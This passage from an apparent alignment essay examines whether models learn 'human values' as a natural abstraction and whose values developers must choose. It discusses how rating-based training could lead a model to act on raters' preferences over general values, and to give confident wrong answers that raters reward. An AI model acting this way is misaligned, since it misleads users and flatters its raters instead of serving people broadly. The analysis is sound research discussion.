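A system that avoids famine and picks a tax level at random gives both groups an outcome they rate 9 on average, so it matters little whose values count. It matters more for abortion. If group A's ratings have weight *p* and group B's have weight 1 − *p*, a ban scores 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*, and legal abortion scores 9 − 7*p*. The ban scores higher if *p* is above one half and legal abortion scores higher if it is below, but either choice gives one group an outcome it rates 2.

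A developer could have the system act only on preferences that every group shares. It would then rank all three tax levels above famine without ranking them against each other, and it would leave abortion law to voters. This avoids choosing between the groups, but a system that runs a hospital can't always stay neutral, because refusing to perform a procedure also favours one side.

### A general concept of what people value

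A learner can have a general concept as well as particular instances of it. A linguist who knows French and Swahili also has a concept of language, and so expects a third language to have some way of asking questions. A model could similarly learn a general concept of what somebody values, since Mormons and atheists alike pursue what they value, defend it and resent those who destroy it. So a model that stored a separate evaluation for each group could also have one concept that deserves the name "human values".

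The plan requires only that a model can learn human values from human text, as it can learn the rules of cricket. The concept need not be one that every civilisation would discover, in the way that any civilisation that can count will probably discover prime numbers. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* makes roughly this optimistic case. It compares "fairness", "betrayal" and "autonomy" to "tree", as concepts that a model can hardly do without if it has to predict what people write. The model would learn them about as vaguely as people do.

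A general concept of values isn't enough to determine whose values to act on, just as the concept of language isn't enough to determine which language to speak. Concepts of particular values have the same problem. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) points out that two people may have entirely different conceptions of freedom, and that the word doesn't specify how or when it applies. One of its examples is a principle in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that favours responses that encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Two groups could both endorse that principle and want opposite answers about gun ownership.

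Wentworth later clarified the 70% estimate for human values in online comments. Wentworth endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and gave it a probability of at least 85%. Wentworth was agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures, and admitted that *Alignment By Default* had explained the distinction poorly.

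The formula based on moral foundations theory treats a group's verdict as a weighted sum of moral concerns. If this is right, Wentworth's clarified claim covers the concerns *m<sub>k</sub>*, such as fairness and loyalty, but not the weights *u<sub>gk</sub>* that each group gives them. The claim is compatible with steerability, because naming a group could change the weights without changing the concerns. But a developer who has to settle a disagreement between groups needs the weights.

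### Too many natural concepts

Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about how AI systems could learn what people value, raised a related objection in *Take 4* (2022). He worries that many natural abstractions could be called "human values", because people have several ways of describing one another, each with its own basic concepts. Sceptics more often worry that human values are not a natural abstraction at all. For example, an economist who infers a smoker's values from her purchases will say that she values cigarettes, while a friend who has heard her resolve to quit will say that she values her health. Both descriptions help to predict what she will do. Steiner thinks that if any such concept is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and that there may be no sharp boundaries between them.

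Persona prompts show that a model can represent the views of different people. Steiner's problem arises even with one person, so it would remain in a model that had learned about only one group. Steiner's conclusion is also milder than the claim that there is no definite target. The structure of the world would still largely pick out human values, but developers would have to choose their examples more carefully and set higher standards for telling good results from bad ones.

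One reply is that some abstractions are more natural than others. A model should rely most on concepts that are easy to learn and predict a lot, which may leave developers with only a few candidates for the concept of human values. But the concept that predicts best may not be one anybody wants a machine to act on. A concept of the smoker's values has to include her cravings if it is to predict her behaviour, and a system that served those cravings would keep her supplied with cigarettes.

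Wentworth makes a similar distinction in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). A person's values are roughly the things that produce yearning when the person imagines them, while goodness is whatever people tell one another they should value. Wentworth's example is that many societies have condemned gay men's attraction to men, usually without changing it. In reply to readers, Wentworth accepts that a norm becomes part of someone's values once the norm itself produces yearning. Survey answers and web text are probably better evidence of goodness in this sense than of private yearnings. A model could therefore match a group's answers perfectly and still mainly represent what the group's members think they ought to say. Wentworth also writes that we don't really know what human values are, or even whether they are a real thing.

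In *Goodhart*, Steiner gives up on finding one true set of values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Steiner argues that even with complete knowledge of a person's brain, one could reach different conclusions about what that person wants. An AI system should therefore learn how people want it to interpret them, and avoid pushing the world into strange situations where reasonable interpretations diverge. The system doesn't need a definite target, because the aim is to reach any point in a fuzzy region of acceptable values. Steiner offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and leaves open how to build such a system.

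*Don’t use the phrase “human values”* (2025) objects that the phrase leaves unclear whose values are meant. They could be those of the speaker, most people, certain people, or people as they would be after reflection. The paper also objects that the phrase blurs what people prefer with what is morally good. Wentworth replied in *The ambiguity of “human values” is a feature, not a bug* (2025) that the vagueness is deliberate, because naming any specific target starts an argument about whether it is the right one. Wentworth thinks the hard part is understanding how minds work and how to point them reliably at anything, not choosing the target.

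This is a fair defence of studying how to point a model at a goal before agreeing on the goal. It gives less support to the original argument, which was attractive because the model would already contain the right target. If developers have to supply *g*, they are specifying part of the target themselves.

### Representing values and being guided by them

A model that speaks for a group on request can represent the group's perspective, but the group's values may not guide it at other times, just as a novelist can write a murderer's monologue without wanting to kill anyone. If a company has a model draft a parental leave policy and names no group, how far the draft favours parents over other employees depends on the model's default perspective, however well it can represent either group.

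The separation between representing values and acting on them is less secure in a language model than in a novelist, because the model acts by speaking as a character. In Gemma, the same direction influences the choices of both the Assistant and an evil character, so a prompt that changes the character can change the values that guide the model's choices. These values depend partly on how reliably post-training keeps the model in the role of the Assistant.

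*Alignment By Default* treats learning human values and acting on them as separate problems. For the second, Wentworth hopes that training on imperfect human feedback will make the system use the concept it has already learned. This requires data good enough to show that the concept is useful, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced the data. He warns that such data may not exist.

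Steerability seems to make it harder to use ratings to train a model to follow human values in general. A model that can represent the values of liberals, Catholics and widows can probably also represent what the people who rate its replies like, and those preferences will usually fit the ratings better than human values in general.

Suppose the ratings include 20 comparisons on which humanity is evenly divided. A general concept of human values gives each possible rating a probability of 0.5. A concept of what the raters like predicts each rating with 80% confidence and gets 16 of the 20 right. The evidence then favours the raters' concept by a factor of

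$$\frac{0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 47$$

Adding thousands of comparisons that everyone agrees on would not reduce this factor, because both concepts predict them equally well. Training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and might still favour the general concept if it is much easier for the model to use. But the example shows how a model could represent everyone's values while acting on those of only a few people.

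### What a developer would have to choose

If the separate-concepts account is right, a developer can choose which group's values the system follows, and this needn't affect how it represents the others. But the model may contain little about the values of a small sect, and nothing in it combines the groups' values into a single judgment for humanity. The developer has to decide which groups to count and how to combine their values. If every group had equal weight, a small religious minority would have as much influence as all women.

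If the adjustable-concept account is right, the developer sets an input that could describe a mixture of groups or a group that no survey covers. Errors in the shared part of the concept would affect everyone, and the model would tend to leave out what makes unusual groups different. For example, a system that decided on treatment for Jehovah's Witnesses from their general profile might give them blood transfusions. Setting the input to "the average person" may not produce a compromise between groups, since Neumann and colleagues found that models often rate a claim's harmfulness for an average person outside the range between their ratings for men and women. Later text could also change the input without anyone intending it.

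If the reports account is right, the model contains no evaluation on a group's behalf that the developer could use. The developer could still train a system to consult the reports, as a civil servant consults polls, and could check many of them against surveys. But a powerful system would face questions that nobody has polled, such as who should own the minerals on an asteroid. Where it had no reports to consult, the system would have to rely on something else, probably its default perspective.

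### The best case on each side

An optimist could point out that nearly every group would condemn the disasters people worry about most, so a model guided by the shared verdict *m(x)* would avoid them whichever group it favoured on abortion or taxes. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes for acceptable behaviour remained accurate on uncontested acts under both a liberal and a conservative persona, so the part of the concept that matters most here seems fairly stable. Developers could also have a model that speaks for many groups look for plans that all of them would accept. And a system may not need a full account of human values. One suggestion in the discussion of *Take 4* is that natural abstractions would be enough if they let an AI complete a limited technical task without strange side effects and then shut down safely.

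Even if models represent this common ground, it may not guide them. Training rewards whatever the raters like, and powerful systems could create situations in which concepts that agree today give different answers. For example, people who all prefer food to famine may disagree completely about whether to let an AI redesign human desires. Even an accurate copy of people's preferences might not be safe. A system that faithfully served majority opinion in 1800 might well have defended slavery in many countries. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it, though they don't find it obvious what to align AI with instead.

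The sceptic is right about contested questions, because someone has to choose whose values count, however the model stores them. On disasters, the optimist's case depends on the shared verdict guiding the model even when nobody names a group. Persona prompts can't show whether it does. A more useful test would look at cases where raters reward something that nearly every group says it doesn't want. For example, raters who are short of time may prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of doubt. A model guided by the shared verdict would say that it doesn't know, rather than give the confident answer that raters reward.
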